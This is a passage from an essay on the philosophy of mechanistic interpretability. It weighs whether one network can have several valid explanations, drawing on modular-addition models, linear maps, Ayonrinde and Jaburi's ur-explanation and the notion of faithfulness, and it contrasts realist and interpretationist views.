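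Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify this restriction in general, but they lean towards it because the success of linear maps followed the model's own performance. The restriction is better justified for Model B, where it follows from how the network works. Attention passes its results to the neurons through weighted sums, so if it had already calculated cos(w(a + b)) for them to use, that wave would be present in their preactivations and a linear map could find it. If only a table of 1,770 entries can extract the angle, the network has not calculated it yet. This argument is weaker for deep networks, where several layers together could decode a quantity stored in a complicated form.

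Researchers can also treat the map as part of the explanation and prefer explanations that are short overall. This fits Dennett's view that a pattern is real only if it allows a shorter description. Describing Model B as a Clock plus a table of 1,770 corrections saves little, whereas a disc describes the preactivations with two numbers for each sum. Preferring short explanations eliminates absurd ones but may not decide between two good ones, and researchers have not agreed on how to weigh simplicity against accuracy. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same argument about probes and never resolved it.

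A third option is to test an explanation on interventions that were not used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a map using some names and tested it on others, the match was poor. The test cases must differ enough from those used for fitting, though, because their maps did work on new sentences with familiar names. For Model B, one could fit a map on half the pairs of numbers and test it on the other half. Unlike a table, which covers only the midpoints it lists, a formula for the disc predicts all of them.

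### What makes an explanation faithful

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that there is a correct explanation to find. In their view, any network that generalises contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour, which they call its *ur-explanation*. It consists of the calculations the network performs on what it has learned to represent.

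A researcher's explanation of a network can be faithful in two ways. It is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate values also match the network's, layer by layer. The distinction resembles Pylyshyn's between weak and strong equivalence. Explanatory faithfulness, the stricter standard, is a realist one.

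They suggest that Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition may meet the stricter standard. That account closely matches the embeddings, the neurons' outputs and the logits, but it doesn't explain how the ReLU layer computes the products. An explanation can therefore match a network everywhere researchers check and still leave out a step.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that a network has only one ur-explanation. They adapt Putnam's argument for scientific realism, that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. Similarly, it would be a strange coincidence if an explanation predicted a network's activity at every layer and held up under interventions but was far from the truth. This supports the view that a successful explanation is roughly right, but gives little reason to think that only one is. In Méloux and colleagues' XOR network,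 two different algorithms passed every intervention, so their success was no reason to prefer one over the other.

The claim of uniqueness covers only the ideal explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the explanations people actually give depend on what those people already know and want to do. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob as saying that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". They also note that every network has a trivial explanation, a complete record of its calculation for a given input. This record is entirely accurate but too detailed to help anyone understand the network.

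### Whether the fault lies in the networks or the standards

In these cases, more than one explanation seemed to fit mostly because of the standards of evidence researchers used. The weights already contained the evidence that later changed their conclusions. The two accounts of the permutation networks seemed to conflict while researchers examined neurons one at a time. Once Wu and colleagues worked out how the neurons combine, a single structure explained both sets of findings in about half the networks. The case for a Clock in Model B weakened once researchers measured its preactivations.

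Some of the non-uniqueness comes from the networks themselves. If two parts of a network can each do the whole task, both are perfect circuits, and a better test will not rule out either one. This duplication is no more a problem for realism than the parallel circuits in language models, because it is a fact about the network's causal organisation.

Even with better tests, researchers will still have to choose how much detail to leave out. For example, they can describe first-layer neurons with or without their weak second frequency, and neither description is a mistake. A realist can accept both as approximately true, but must then give up the idea that the weights single out one *short* explanation, which an interpretationist does not need.
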